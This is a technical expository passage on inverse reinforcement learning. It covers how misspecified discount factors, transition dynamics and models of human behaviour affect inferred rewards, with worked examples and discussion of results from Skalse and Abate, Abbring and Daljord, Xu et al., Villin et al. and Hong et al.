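The evaluation can also use the learner's own discount factor, 0.90. As with transitions, the proof uses two demonstrators who behave identically. Both have γ2 = 0.91, but on the detour one earns −45.5 and then 51, while the other earns 0 and then 1. The detour is worth 0.91 to both, since −45.5 + 0.91 × 51 = 0.91 × 1 = 0.91. At 0.90, however, the first demonstrator's rewards make the detour worth only 0.40, less than the direct route. The learner therefore cannot tell from choices made at 0.91 which route each demonstrator's reward would favour at 0.90.

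Every reward in these examples already depends only on the state and action, so requiring that form would rule out S'-redistribution but not these examples. A preference for small rewards does help if the learned reward is evaluated with the demonstrator's own discount factor. The smallest reward that fits the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices gives about 0.15 for the step to s1, 0.13 for the step from s1 to s2, and −0.15 for the direct route. With a discount factor of 0.91, this reward makes the detour better by 0.41, almost exactly the true margin.

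Over long delays, an error of 0.001 in γ can change a decision even without extreme rewards in the thousands. For example, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.366 at γ = 0.99 and 0.405 at γ = 0.991. Paying 38 now to receive 100 after 100 steps is therefore a bad investment at γ = 0.99 and a good one at γ = 0.991.

### Choosing a discount factor

Researchers often choose the discount factor from domain knowledge and then learn the reward with that value fixed, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024). In empirical studies, economists also usually fix it at a plausible value such as 0.95, often without an economic justification, according to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018).

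Computation time can also influence the choice of discount factor. A standard way to solve a decision problem is to apply the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this becomes very slow when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Each pass is only guaranteed to reduce the remaining error to γ times its previous size, so a thousandfold reduction can take about 66 passes at γ = 0.90 and almost 690 at γ = 0.99. An engineer may therefore choose 0.90 for speed, which has nothing to do with the demonstrator.

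Measurements of human patience don't determine the right discount factor either. Skalse and Abate cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Marco Percoco and Peter Nijkamp as evidence that estimates of human discount rates vary fairly widely. Abbring and Daljord cite a 2002 review by Shane Frederick and colleagues, which found that estimates vary substantially with the population and the kind of choice. A value from one setting may therefore be wrong in another, even if the original study measured it well. The learner must also convert the value to the right time step. An annual discount factor of 0.95, for example, corresponds to about 0.99986 per day.

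In this context, an error of 0.01 is small. The theorem also applies to much smaller errors, such as a millionth, but the concern about the discount factor does not depend on errors that small.

### Estimating it from behaviour

Without further restrictions, a learner can't correct this error by inferring the discount factor together with the reward. Economists study this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which are close relatives of the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models. Abbring and Daljord restate an earlier result that, once the reward of one action is fixed, every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 has a reward function that fits the data perfectly. In the three-state example, a demonstrator who takes the detour 60.1% of the time may have a final reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.91, or a final reward of 1.82 and a discount factor of 0.5.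 Both pairs fit equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that the learner has the right γ.

Abbring and Daljord study what a learner gains from an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a variable affects expected future rewards but not current ones. For example, a study of game consoles assumed that the expected quality of future releases affects whether people buy now, but not what they enjoy today. If buyers respond strongly to changes in that expected quality, they must care about the future. Each restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown.

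The equation can have several solutions. As a simplified example, suppose people hear that signing up for a service will bring them a benefit of 1 in the next period and a cost of 1 in the period after that, and this news raises the log-odds of signing up by 0.24. With β = 1, the discount factor must satisfy γ − γ² = 0.24, so it could be 0.4 or 0.6. Abbring and Daljord prove that, if values near 1 are ruled out, an exclusion restriction generally narrows the possibilities to a finite set, but not always to a single value. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, only one value remains. Using several restrictions together can eliminate false solutions, since the true discount factor must satisfy all of them.

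These results depend on the rest of the behavioural model. Abbring and Daljord assume that the distribution of the noise in people's choices is known. They cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that, if this distribution is left almost unrestricted, any discount factor can fit the data. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), applied studies also tend to add other restrictions, such as a particular formula for the payoffs.

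Another approach is to compare several demonstrators. Yao and colleagues assume that a group of experts share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. In their example, some doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others, which Yao and colleagues interpret as giving more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

A simplified version of the three-state example shows why the number of experts matters. Suppose three Boltzmann-rational experts with β = 1 share the original reward but have discount factors of 0.91, 0.7 and 0.5. Their log-odds of taking the detour are 0.41, 0.20 and 0. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.90 for the first expert can fit any two experts but not all three, so the third makes the error detectable. The gap between the first two experts' log-odds requires a final reward of 0.21/0.20 = 1.05, while the gap between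 the last two requires 0.20/0.20 = 1. But in an environment this small, the learner could not detect an error that lowered all three discount factors by 0.01, because it could fit the same log-odds by inferring a slightly worse direct route.

Yao and colleagues analyse this problem for rewards that depend only on the state. For the maximal causal entropy model, they show that if the discount factors are wrong, either no reward function reproduces the experts' policies, or exactly one does (up to an added constant), and it may not be the true one. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit. They conclude that both the discount factors and the reward are identifiable in many applications.

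They also found that simply adding the discount factors to an existing algorithm as extra unknowns does not work reliably. When they did this with the oldest method, which uses linear programming, it sometimes gave several experts the same discount factor, so no reward could explain why the experts behaved differently. The replacement algorithm searches over sets of discount factors and, for each set, looks for a reward that clearly separates the experts' policies.

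The method's results depend heavily on the assumption that the doctors share a reward. If an aggressive doctor worries more about the harms of ventilation, the method may wrongly attribute this difference in values to a difference in patience.

### When a wrong discount factor helps

In some experiments, learners did better with a discount factor that was deliberately set too low. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) attributes this to overfitting. With a high discount factor, a learner can explain an action by rewards far in the future, so it has more ways to overfit a small sample of behaviour than it would with a lower one.

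Their main theorem bounds the loss from following the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ1)² × √(log(|S| |Π| / δ) / 2N) + R_max × (γ2 − γ1)/((1 − γ2)(1 − γ1))

N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ1. The first term represents error from limited data and grows with γ1. The second represents error from planning with the wrong discount factor and falls to zero when γ1 reaches γ2. The sum may be smallest at an intermediate value of γ1.

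The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. With γ2 = 0.99 and γ1 = 0.90, the second term alone is 90 × R_max, and no policy can lose more than 100 × R_max. The proof also has a gap. In the main text, the error from limited data falls as N grows, but the derivation in the appendix gives a threshold that rises with the square root of N. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

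Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four kinds of grid. Two kinds had rewards only at a few goals, with 4 goals on a 10-by-10 grid and 6 on a 15-by-15 grid. In the other two, both 10 by 10, rewards depended on the colours of nearby objects. The agent had nine actions and moved at random 10% of the time. One algorithm, based on linear programming, used a discount factor with a true value of 0.99. The other, based on maximum entropy, instead used a fixed planning horizon with a true value of 20 steps. Xu and colleagues generated 10 environments of each kind, varied the number of demonstrations, and counted the squares where the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's.

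In all four tasks, and with every amount of data, the best discount factor or horizon was below the true one. With few demonstrations, the number of errors typically fell as the discount factor rose, reached a minimum, and then climbed sharply. The learner could find a good discount factor without knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues drew 20 candidates, fitted a reward with each on 80% of the data, and kept the one that best predicted the other 20%. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, and clearly better than using the true value. They considered only values up to the true one, so the study does not show what happens when a learner assumes a higher value.

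These gains are compatible with the impossibility theorem because the theorem concerns the inferred reward itself, while Xu and colleagues evaluate the policy produced by planning with that reward and the learner's assumed discount factor. Their evaluation is the test for imitation. Suppose the learner in the three-state example returns the shaped reward of 45 and then −49. If it plans with its assumed discount factor of 0.90, it takes the detour like the demonstrator and makes no errors by Xu and colleagues' count. A planner using the same reward and the demonstrator's true discount factor of 0.91 takes the direct route.

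The theorem also covers every possible reward function and assumes that the learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy. The experiments averaged over simple rewards without the large offsetting gains and losses that the theorem relies on, and a low discount factor helped largely because data were scarce. Someone who wants to copy a demonstrator can therefore reasonably treat the discount factor as a setting to tune, but the experiments give no reason to think that a lower value brings the inferred reward closer to the true one.

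### When people don't discount exponentially

So far the learner has assumed the wrong discount factor but has been right that the demonstrator discounts exponentially. That second assumption may also be wrong, since psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. The sensitivity paper left open whether a similar theorem holds for such demonstrators. The longer paper of November 2024 cites algorithms for people who discount roughly hyperbolically. A month later, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the theory in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

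A gym membership illustrates the difficulty. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, with one step between each, while going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership seems better than going home. Once the person has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home instead. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

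A learner that assumes exponential discounting cannot infer that the person bought the membership hoping to exercise, whatever value of γ it uses. It observes only the purchase and the return home. If going home earns 0, the learner can explain the purchase only by assigning it a reward of at least 0, when the true reward is −1.

Even the right discount formula doesn't determine what a person will do. A naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated person foresees that they won't use it and never buys it. Skalse and Abate therefore define three versions of the Boltzmann-rational model for general discounting. They prove that observing a demonstrator who follows these models does not, in general, give the learner enough information to identify the optimal policy. Most of their results assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic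 discount weights add up to infinity over an endless future.

This result concerns ambiguity under a correct model, so we can't use it to tell how much damage a small error in k would do. But if a learner cannot identify the best policy even with the right k, it already lacked that guarantee before any error in k.

Economists often use a simpler approximation with two parameters. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of b × γ^t, where the present-bias factor b reduces the weight of everything after the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated people who discount this way. With two suitable exclusion restrictions, only finitely many pairs of b and γ fit the data, and usually just one. But in simulations of a three-period model where only one pair fits, b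 and γ were still hard to estimate separately from a finite sample, even though their product was easy to estimate. For example, b = 0.75 with γ = 0.96 and b = 0.80 with γ = 0.90 both give a reward one step away a weight of 0.72. Two steps away, the weights differ only slightly, at 0.69 and 0.65.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals directly. Many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. Someone who foresees such a reversal may pay to restrict their later choices, for instance by locking savings away. Patience alone can't easily explain why someone would give up options for no immediate benefit, so such choices could help a learner distinguish b from γ.

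## Which models of behaviour tolerate which errors

None of the three standard behavioural models tolerates a wrong τ or γ, but they differ in which other errors they tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) compared them using two tests. The looser test requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stricter test requires both rewards to rank policies in the same order, which means the STARC distance between them is 0.

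| How the demonstrator differs from the learner's model | Optimality | Boltzmann-rational | Maximal causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different temperature or entropy weight | No such parameter | Policy order correct | Policy order correct |
| Another kind of noise, with the best actions still likeliest | No guarantee | Optimal policies correct | No guarantee |
| Follows a noisy model other than the learner's | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
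| Different transition function | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Different discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

### Optimality

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. Under this model, a demonstrator's behaviour changes only when the set of optimal actions changes. If the demonstrator departs from the model's prediction and the learner can still find a reward that explains the behaviour, that reward must have different optimal actions from the true reward, so it fails even the looser test.

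In the 2023 analysis, the learner considers only which actions the demonstrator ever takes, not how often. The Boltzmann-rational operator runs the workshop machine fast 73% of the time and slow 27%, so this learner concludes that the operator is indifferent between the two speeds. It would conclude the same if the operator ran the machine slow for one hour in a thousand. A practical algorithm could treat the most frequent action as optimal and would then interpret this operator correctly, but only because its designer had added a rule about noise that the optimality model lacks.

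The problem is worse under the STARC distance, because optimal behaviour reveals little about how the options below the best one rank. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for tea, coffee and juice lead to the same optimal behaviour as rewards of 10, 0 and 9, but the two reward functions are 0.82 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that, unless the environment has just one state and two actions, the optimality model is not ε-robust to anything when ε is below a certain threshold. With three drinks, that threshold is 0.87.

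### Boltzmann rationality

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that more frequent actions have higher Q-values. It therefore finds the correct optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal actions most often. Skalse and Abate proved that the model passes the looser test for exactly these demonstrators. They include someone who errs 10% of the time regardless of the stakes, and someone who is careful in some states and careless in others. A flawless demonstrator gives some actions zero probability, which the model does not allow, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such actions as rare.

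The guarantee covers only which option ranks first. Suppose someone's true rewards are 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for juice, but they choose tea 40% of the time, juice 35% and coffee 25%. The learner correctly infers that tea is best, but it also infers that juice is nearly as good, which puts the inferred reward at a distance of 0.60 from the true one. Inferring complete indifference would have given a smaller distance, since that is always 0.5 away.

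To get the whole policy order right, the learner can be wrong only about the temperature. If the demonstrator's temperature parameter is β2 and the learner assumes β1, the learner can explain the behaviour by rescaling the reward, because

β2 × Q(s, a) = β1 × [(β2/β1) × Q(s, a)]

and multiplying every reward by β2/β1 multiplies every Q-value by the same number. A learner that assumes β = 2 for an operator with β = 1 infers rewards half their true size, which leaves the policy order unchanged. With a wrong τ, the learner needs a reward R′ that satisfies

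E under τ1 of [R′(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] = E under τ2 of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)]

where V is the demonstrator's optimal value function. No single multiplier solves this for every state and action. The equation also fixes only the average of R′ under τ1, while the demonstrator's actual prospects depend on averages under τ2.

The temperature may depend on the reward, so the theorem allows for people who concentrate harder when more is at stake, but for any given reward it must be the same in every state. Suppose tea is better than coffee by 1.5 in the morning and by 1 in the evening, and the demonstrator is sleepy in the morning, with β = 0.5 then and β = 1 in the evening. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers advantages of 0.75 and 1. It correctly infers that tea is better both times, but wrongly infers that tea's advantage is larger in the evening.

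A model with noise must be somewhat sensitive to the scale of the reward. Skalse and Abate show that a continuous model that ignored scale would predict the same behaviour for every reward. Shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the prediction unchanged, so it would have to equal the prediction for a reward of zero. For a single demonstrator, a mistake about scale doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. But it matters if someone later adds up the inferred rewards of several people, because a person whose temperature the learner got wrong will count for too much or too little.

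### Maximal causal entropy

The maximal causal entropy model tolerates a wrong entropy weight, α. Dividing its objective by α leaves R/α plus the entropy, so doubling α has the same effect on behaviour as halving every reward, which doesn't change how the rewards rank policies. Skalse and Abate proved that no other error preserves this ranking.

The maximal causal entropy model can make a suboptimal action the most likely one, which is why a learner that assumes either of the two noisy models can go wrong when the behaviour follows the other. Suppose a courier chooses between a road and a ridge. Either lane of the road earns 1. On the ridge, one path earns 1.2 and the other −10. These rewards come one step after the choice, nothing later matters, and γ is 0.9. The ridge is the better choice, because it is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and the road is worth 0.9. But a courier who follows the maximal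 causal entropy model with α = 1 takes the road 61% of the time, because the model also values randomness and the courier can choose lanes at random without losing reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the road is better.

A Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1, for whom the right line on the ridge earns only 0.5, also takes the road 61% of the time, and for this courier the road really is better. A learner that assumes maximal causal entropy would attribute part of the road's popularity to the freedom to choose lanes. It would infer that the right line on the ridge earns about 1.2, which would make the ridge better. The two couriers behave almost identically, and each learner ranks the two routes in the wrong order when the courier follows the other model.

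### What a tolerable error looks like

The sensitivity paper by Skalse and Abate contains a general rule for which demonstrators a learner can handle. It applies to any model f that identifies the policy order when it is correct, as both noisy models do when the learner's own τ and γ are the yardstick. Such a model is ε-robust to misspecification with a different model g exactly when there is a function t that alters rewards so that, for every reward R,

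g(R) = f(t(R)) and d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε

In other words, the demonstrator must behave exactly as the learner's model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward.

To prove this, first suppose the demonstrator behaves like someone with the reward t(R). The learner then returns t(R) or a reward with the same policy order, and either is within ε of R. Conversely, if f is ε-robust, let t(R) be any reward the learner could use to explain the behaviour g(R). Robustness means that this reward is within ε of R.

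A wrong temperature fits the rule with t(R) = (β2/β1) × R, which is at distance 0 from R, but a wrong τ does not fit it. In the coin example, the learner assumes a fair coin when the actual coin lands heads 51% of the time. If a player's rewards are 49 for heads and −50 for tails, the bet is worth −0.5 on a fair coin but +0.49 on the actual one, so the player leans towards accepting. The learner can explain this only with a reward that makes the bet worth +0.49 on a fair coin. Measured with a fair coin, t(R) is the opposite of the player's reward, at a distance of 1.

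The rule stays close to the definition of robustness, and Skalse and Abate themselves find it hard to interpret. Its use is that it turns a question about behaviour into one about rewards, where geometry can give an answer. The function t may shape, redistribute and rescale the reward freely. Beyond that, a distance of ε corresponds to an angle θ with sin(θ/2) = ε, and the shortest change that turns c(R) through this angle has length ‖c(R)‖ × sin θ. The limit on any further change is therefore

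‖R − t(R)‖ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ × sin(2 arcsin ε)

or about 2ε × ‖c(R)‖ when ε is small. This is the version in the longer paper, which states it for ε below 0.5. The limit in the sensitivity paper is only about half as large, because the proof there leaves out the factor of ½ in the definition of the distance.

For rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the three drinks, c(R) is (1, 0, −1), which has length 1.41. With ε = 0.1, the change in the rewards may have a length of up to 0.28. Raising the reward for coffee by 0.28 produces a distance of 0.08.

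### Small changes in the observed policy

A real learner sees a finite sample of actions, so its estimate of the policy is always slightly off. People also depart from any model in small, unanticipated ways. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee that the error in the inferred reward stays within ε, for any ε below 1, however small the change in behaviour. This result covers both noisy models, which are continuous in that a slight change in the reward changes the predicted policy only slightly.

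The proof starts from the fact that a model is ε-robust to changes of size δ exactly when any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. If two such rewards produced policies within δ of each other, a demonstrator with either reward could act as the model predicts for the other, and follow the model for all remaining rewards. Their behaviour would always be within δ of the model's prediction, but the learner would mistake one reward for the other.

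In a continuous model, there are always very different rewards that produce almost the same behaviour, because a tiny reward and its negative both make behaviour nearly random. With rewards of 0.002, 0.001 and 0 for tea, coffee and juice, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses tea 33.37% of the time and juice 33.30%. Reversing the signs of the rewards swaps these two percentages. The two reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1, but telling them apart reliably would take well over a million observed choices.

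This person hardly cares what they drink, so confusing the two rewards loses them at most 0.002 in reward per drink. The STARC distance between the two rewards is still the maximum, because it ignores scale. Skalse and Abate accept that the example is not very worrying by itself, since few people have rewards so close to zero. But they prove that requiring every reward vector to have at least a certain length does not help. Adding 1 to every drink's reward changes nobody's choices, so rewards of 1.001, 1 and 0.999 describe someone just as indifferent but form a much longer vector.

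It does help to limit the strength of the preferences, measured by the length of c(R) after all shaping and redistribution have been removed. This strength needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a Boltzmann-rational person with rewards of 1,000, 900 and 0 practically always chooses tea, and so does one with rewards of 1,000, 0 and 900, although these rewards are 0.82 apart. When the strength lies between two positive limits, rewards that order policies differently cannot produce policies that are arbitrarily close. For every ε there is therefore some δ for which both noisy models are robust, though δ may be very small. The theorem is thus a problem mainly when demonstrators care very little or almost never make mistakes.

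### Models that are not invariant

The theorems on τ and γ would not apply to a model that is not invariant to redistribution or shaping, but its demonstrator would have to behave differently under two rewards that rank every policy in the same way. For example, if shaping added a bonus for breakdowns and an offsetting penalty for the repair that follows, the operator of the workshop machine might break it more often because they ignored the penalty.

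Some people behave like this, and many more are averse to risk. But expected reward does not describe what a risk-averse operator wants, so the policy order would be the wrong standard for judging the learner. Even if the theorems do not apply to the new model, someone would still have to prove that it tolerates the error.

### Restricting the rewards

Another way to avoid the conclusions of the theorems on τ and γ is to restrict the set of rewards to exclude the pairs those theorems rely on.

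One candidate is the set of rewards that are zero on all transitions but one. No two of them differ by shaping, so the theorem on γ no longer applies. Skalse and Abate state that the discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal. This is true in a deterministic world, where an agent that wants to reach the one rewarded transition should always take the shortest path to it, so an error in γ is harmless for a learner that assumes the agent is optimal.

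When transitions are random, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor γ can fail to order policies correctly. Suppose a risky path reaches the rewarded transition after one step with probability 0.85 and otherwise never reaches it, while a safe path always reaches it after three steps. The safe path is better if γ² is greater than 0.85, so the agent should take the risky path at γ = 0.90 and the safe one at γ = 0.95. A learner with the wrong γ may then find that no reward in the set explains the agent's choice. If the learner already knows which transition carries the reward, it can still order the policies correctly, because it only has to learn the reward's sign.

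For errors in τ, the natural restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state and action. Researchers often do this anyway, and it rules out redistribution by itself, since there is no longer any reward to move between outcomes. But Skalse and Abate point out that shaping and redistribution can still combine to turn one such reward into another. Shaping R(s, a) adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which depends on the next state. Redistribution under τ1 then replaces Φ(s′) with its average:

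R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E under τ1 of [Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

The result again depends only on the state and action, and a learner that assumes τ1 predicts the same behaviour from R′ as from R. To judge R′ under τ2, add and subtract the average of Φ under τ2:

R′(s, a) = { R(s, a) + γ E under τ2 of [Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) } + γ (E under τ1 − E under τ2)[Φ(S′)]

The part in braces orders policies the same way as R does under τ2. The last term can change this order. It is proportional to the size of Φ and vanishes if the two transition functions agree.

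In the workshop, let a fast hour earn 2.4 whether or not the machine breaks, a slow hour 1 and an hour of repair 0. The learner assumes that running fast breaks the machine 25% of the time, when the true figure is 26%. With Φ = 200 for a broken machine and 0 for a working one, the altered reward is 42.4 for a fast hour and −200 for an hour of repair. At the two breakdown rates, a fast hour less the discounted cost of the repair it may cause is worth

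42.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 × 200 = 2.4

42.4 − 0.26 × 0.8 × 200 = 0.8

The learner therefore cannot distinguish the altered reward from the original, but at the actual breakdown rate the altered reward makes running slow the better policy. Any Φ above about 149 would do the same.

Restricting the reward further can remove the residue altogether. Suppose the operator's reward depends only on whether the machine is working, and a working hour is worth ρ more than an hour of repair. Running fast then has no benefit and risks a breakdown. If a fast hour breaks the machine with probability p, a Boltzmann-rational operator's log-odds of running it slow are βγpρ. A learner that assumes p is 25% when it is 26% infers a ρ that is 0.26/0.25 = 1.04 times the true value, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

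Here the wrong transition function τ has the same effect as a wrong temperature. By Skalse and Abate's results, the Boltzmann-rational model preserves the policy order exactly only if this holds for every reward in a restricted set. That set contains no reward that describes an operator who runs the machine fast to earn more but also wants to avoid repairs, so the guarantee does not apply to such an operator.

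A prior is less drastic because it treats extreme rewards as unlikely instead of impossible, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. In the example of the operator who earns 2.4 for a fast hour, if the learner considers only rewards between −15 and 15 for an hour of repair, Φ can be at most 15 for a broken machine, since the true value is 0. A one-point error in the breakdown rate then lowers the hourly value of running fast by at most about 0.12, which is far too little to make running slow look better. This protection comes entirely from the prior, so it is only as good as the evidence that operators don't find repairs extremely unpleasant.

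### Demonstrations from several worlds

Data from a different environment can narrow down the candidates, while more data from the same one would not. On a machine that breaks 10% of the time, a fast hour is worth 42.4 − 0.10 × 0.8 × 200 = 26.4 under the altered reward, compared with 2.4 under the original. An operator with the altered reward would almost never run this machine slow. If the learner knows both breakdown rates, observing a Boltzmann-rational operator on both machines determines the state-action reward up to an added constant.

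*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how a learner should choose the worlds in which to watch an expert. It assumes that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. The learner knows the dynamics of every available world. It first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the world whose demonstrations would add the most new information.

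The loss from planning with the learned reward, in the worst of the available worlds, provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of worlds, although the initial cycle takes longer when there are more. For a new world, the bound has a second term that more data from the available worlds cannot reduce. This bias comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new world but in none of the available ones. For example, if no available machine ever breaks, the learner cannot find out how much the operator dislikes repairs.

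In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten random worlds and tested the result on 1,000 new ones. The worst loss was 0.13 when the learner actively chose its worlds from the start, 0.20 when it cycled through them, and 0.24 when it stayed in one. With 100 random mazes, active choice did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. These active learners skipped the initial cycle that the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover the best results.

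The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the dynamics exactly. Suppose that, in the workshop example, the learner watches the Boltzmann-rational operator on two machines. It correctly assumes that the first breaks 10% of the time, but assumes 25% for the second when the true figure is 26%. If it sets the reward for a slow hour to 1, the only reward that fits the behaviour on both machines gives 2.41 for a fast hour and −0.13 for an hour of repair, while the true values are 2.4 and 0. If the learner had watched only the second machine, any reward for repair would have fit.

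The benefit depends on how different the machines are. If the first machine breaks 24% of the time instead of 10%, and the learner knows this, the same one-point mistake about the second machine leads to inferred rewards of 2.78 and −1.99. The error in the reward for repair is 15 times larger, because the learner must infer that reward from a much smaller difference in behaviour.

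## Fitting reward parameters by maximum likelihood with a biased human model

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for the rewards inferred with it to be accurate. They found that in the worst case, even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred rewards inaccurate. But they also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They consider this second result more important.

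Their learner does not search through every possible reward function. It knows the reward up to a list of parameters w, such as the weights on a few features of the environment. In the three-state example, the learner might know that the direct route earns 0.5 and the first step of the detour earns 0, so that the reward w for the second step is the only unknown. The learner then picks the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the w that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model f:

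ŵ = the w that maximises Σ log P_f(a_i | s_i; w)

The sum runs over the recorded state-action pairs. Hong and colleagues measure reward error by ‖ŵ − w*‖², the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true parameters.

They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's actual policy and the policy the model predicts for the same reward:

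D = Σ_a P_g(a | s; w*) × log [ P_g(a | s; w*) / P_f(a | s; w*) ]

The divergence is the average amount by which the model underestimates the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. If the workshop operator runs the machine fast 73% of the time and the model predicts 54%, the divergence is 0.08. Over 100 observed hours, the evidence against the model then typically reaches a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. Now suppose a fast hour earns 2.4 whether or not the machine breaks, and the learner's only mistake is to assume a breakdown rate of 25% when the true rate is 26%. The divergence is then about 0.000017, and the same amount of evidence would take more than 450,000 hours to accumulate.

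### An almost perfect model and the wrong reward

The negative theorem concerns continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Even if the model of the demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the real demonstrator in KL divergence, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters can exceed half its maximum.

The construction depends on which actions appear in the data. Suppose a painter sets a mixing dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two candidate rewards are w = 0 and w = 1. A painter with w = 0 chooses a setting below 0.5 three quarters of the time, and a painter with w = 1 chooses one above 0.5 three quarters of the time. The true value is w = 0, and 75 of the 100 recorded settings are below 0.5. With a correct model, the data are 3⁵⁰ times as probable under w = 0 as under w = 1.

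Suppose the learner's model swaps its two predictions within an interval one billionth wide around each recorded setting. Everywhere else the model remains correct, apart from a tiny adjustment to keep the total probability at 1. The painter will almost never choose a setting inside these intervals, so the KL divergence is below one ten-millionth, and narrower intervals would reduce it further. But the likelihood depends only on the model's predictions at the recorded settings, which all lie inside the intervals, so the learner concludes that w = 1 is 3⁵⁰ times as probable as w = 0.

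This trick would fail with only ten dial positions, because each recorded position would have a sizeable probability and a wrong prediction there would noticeably increase the divergence.

This failure is less worrying than those on the slippery grid and the three-state detour, because someone has to know the data before choosing where the model is wrong. If the painter supplied another 100 settings, practically none would fall in the intervals, and the learner would correctly infer w = 0, whereas unlimited data would not help on the slippery grid. Hong and colleagues call these biases adversarial, and it is hard to think of a human bias that would behave like this.

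### The bound under strong log-concavity

The positive theorem assumes that the learner's model is strongly log-concave. This condition concerns how the model's log-probability for fixed demonstrator behaviour varies with the parameters w. The model is log-concave if the plot of this log-probability against w never bends upwards, and strongly log-concave with constant c if the plot also curves downwards in every direction at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)x². The plot is then a dome with one peak and no level ridge. When c is small, the dome is nearly flat in some direction, and a large change in the reward in that direction hardly affects the predicted behaviour.

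Under this assumption, Hong and colleagues prove that the expected squared error satisfies

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average D

where the average is over the states in which the learner observes the demonstrator.

Suppose the data is unlimited, and let L(w) be the average log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. Since ŵ maximizes L, strong concavity implies that L at the true parameters w* is lower than L(ŵ) by at least (c/2) × ‖ŵ − w*‖². The average D is the gap between L(w*) and the average log-likelihood under a perfect description of the demonstrator. No choice of w can achieve a higher likelihood than a perfect description, so L(w*) is lower than L(ŵ) by at most the average D. Combining these two inequalities gives the bound. With a finite sample there is also sampling error, which remains even when the model is exactly right.

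In the three-state example, the demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.91, the learner assumes 0.90, and the true w is 1. The learner infers w = 1.011, a squared error of 0.00012. If w is known to lie between −1 and 3, then c is about 0.07, and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.00033. The learner assumes that the first step is worth 0, which rules out the reward of 45 followed by −49 that fitted the same behaviour and reversed the demonstrator's preference.

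The theorem's bound on the squared distance between the parameters is proportional to the divergence, so the learner has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the distance itself.

Strong log-concavity is easiest to analyze for a single choice by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose rewards are a weighted sum of known features. The log-likelihood is then always concave in the weights. It is strongly concave only if the weights are bounded and the options differ in enough ways to reveal every weight. The bound is needed because a demonstrator with very strong preferences almost always makes the same choice, so strengthening those preferences changes almost nothing.

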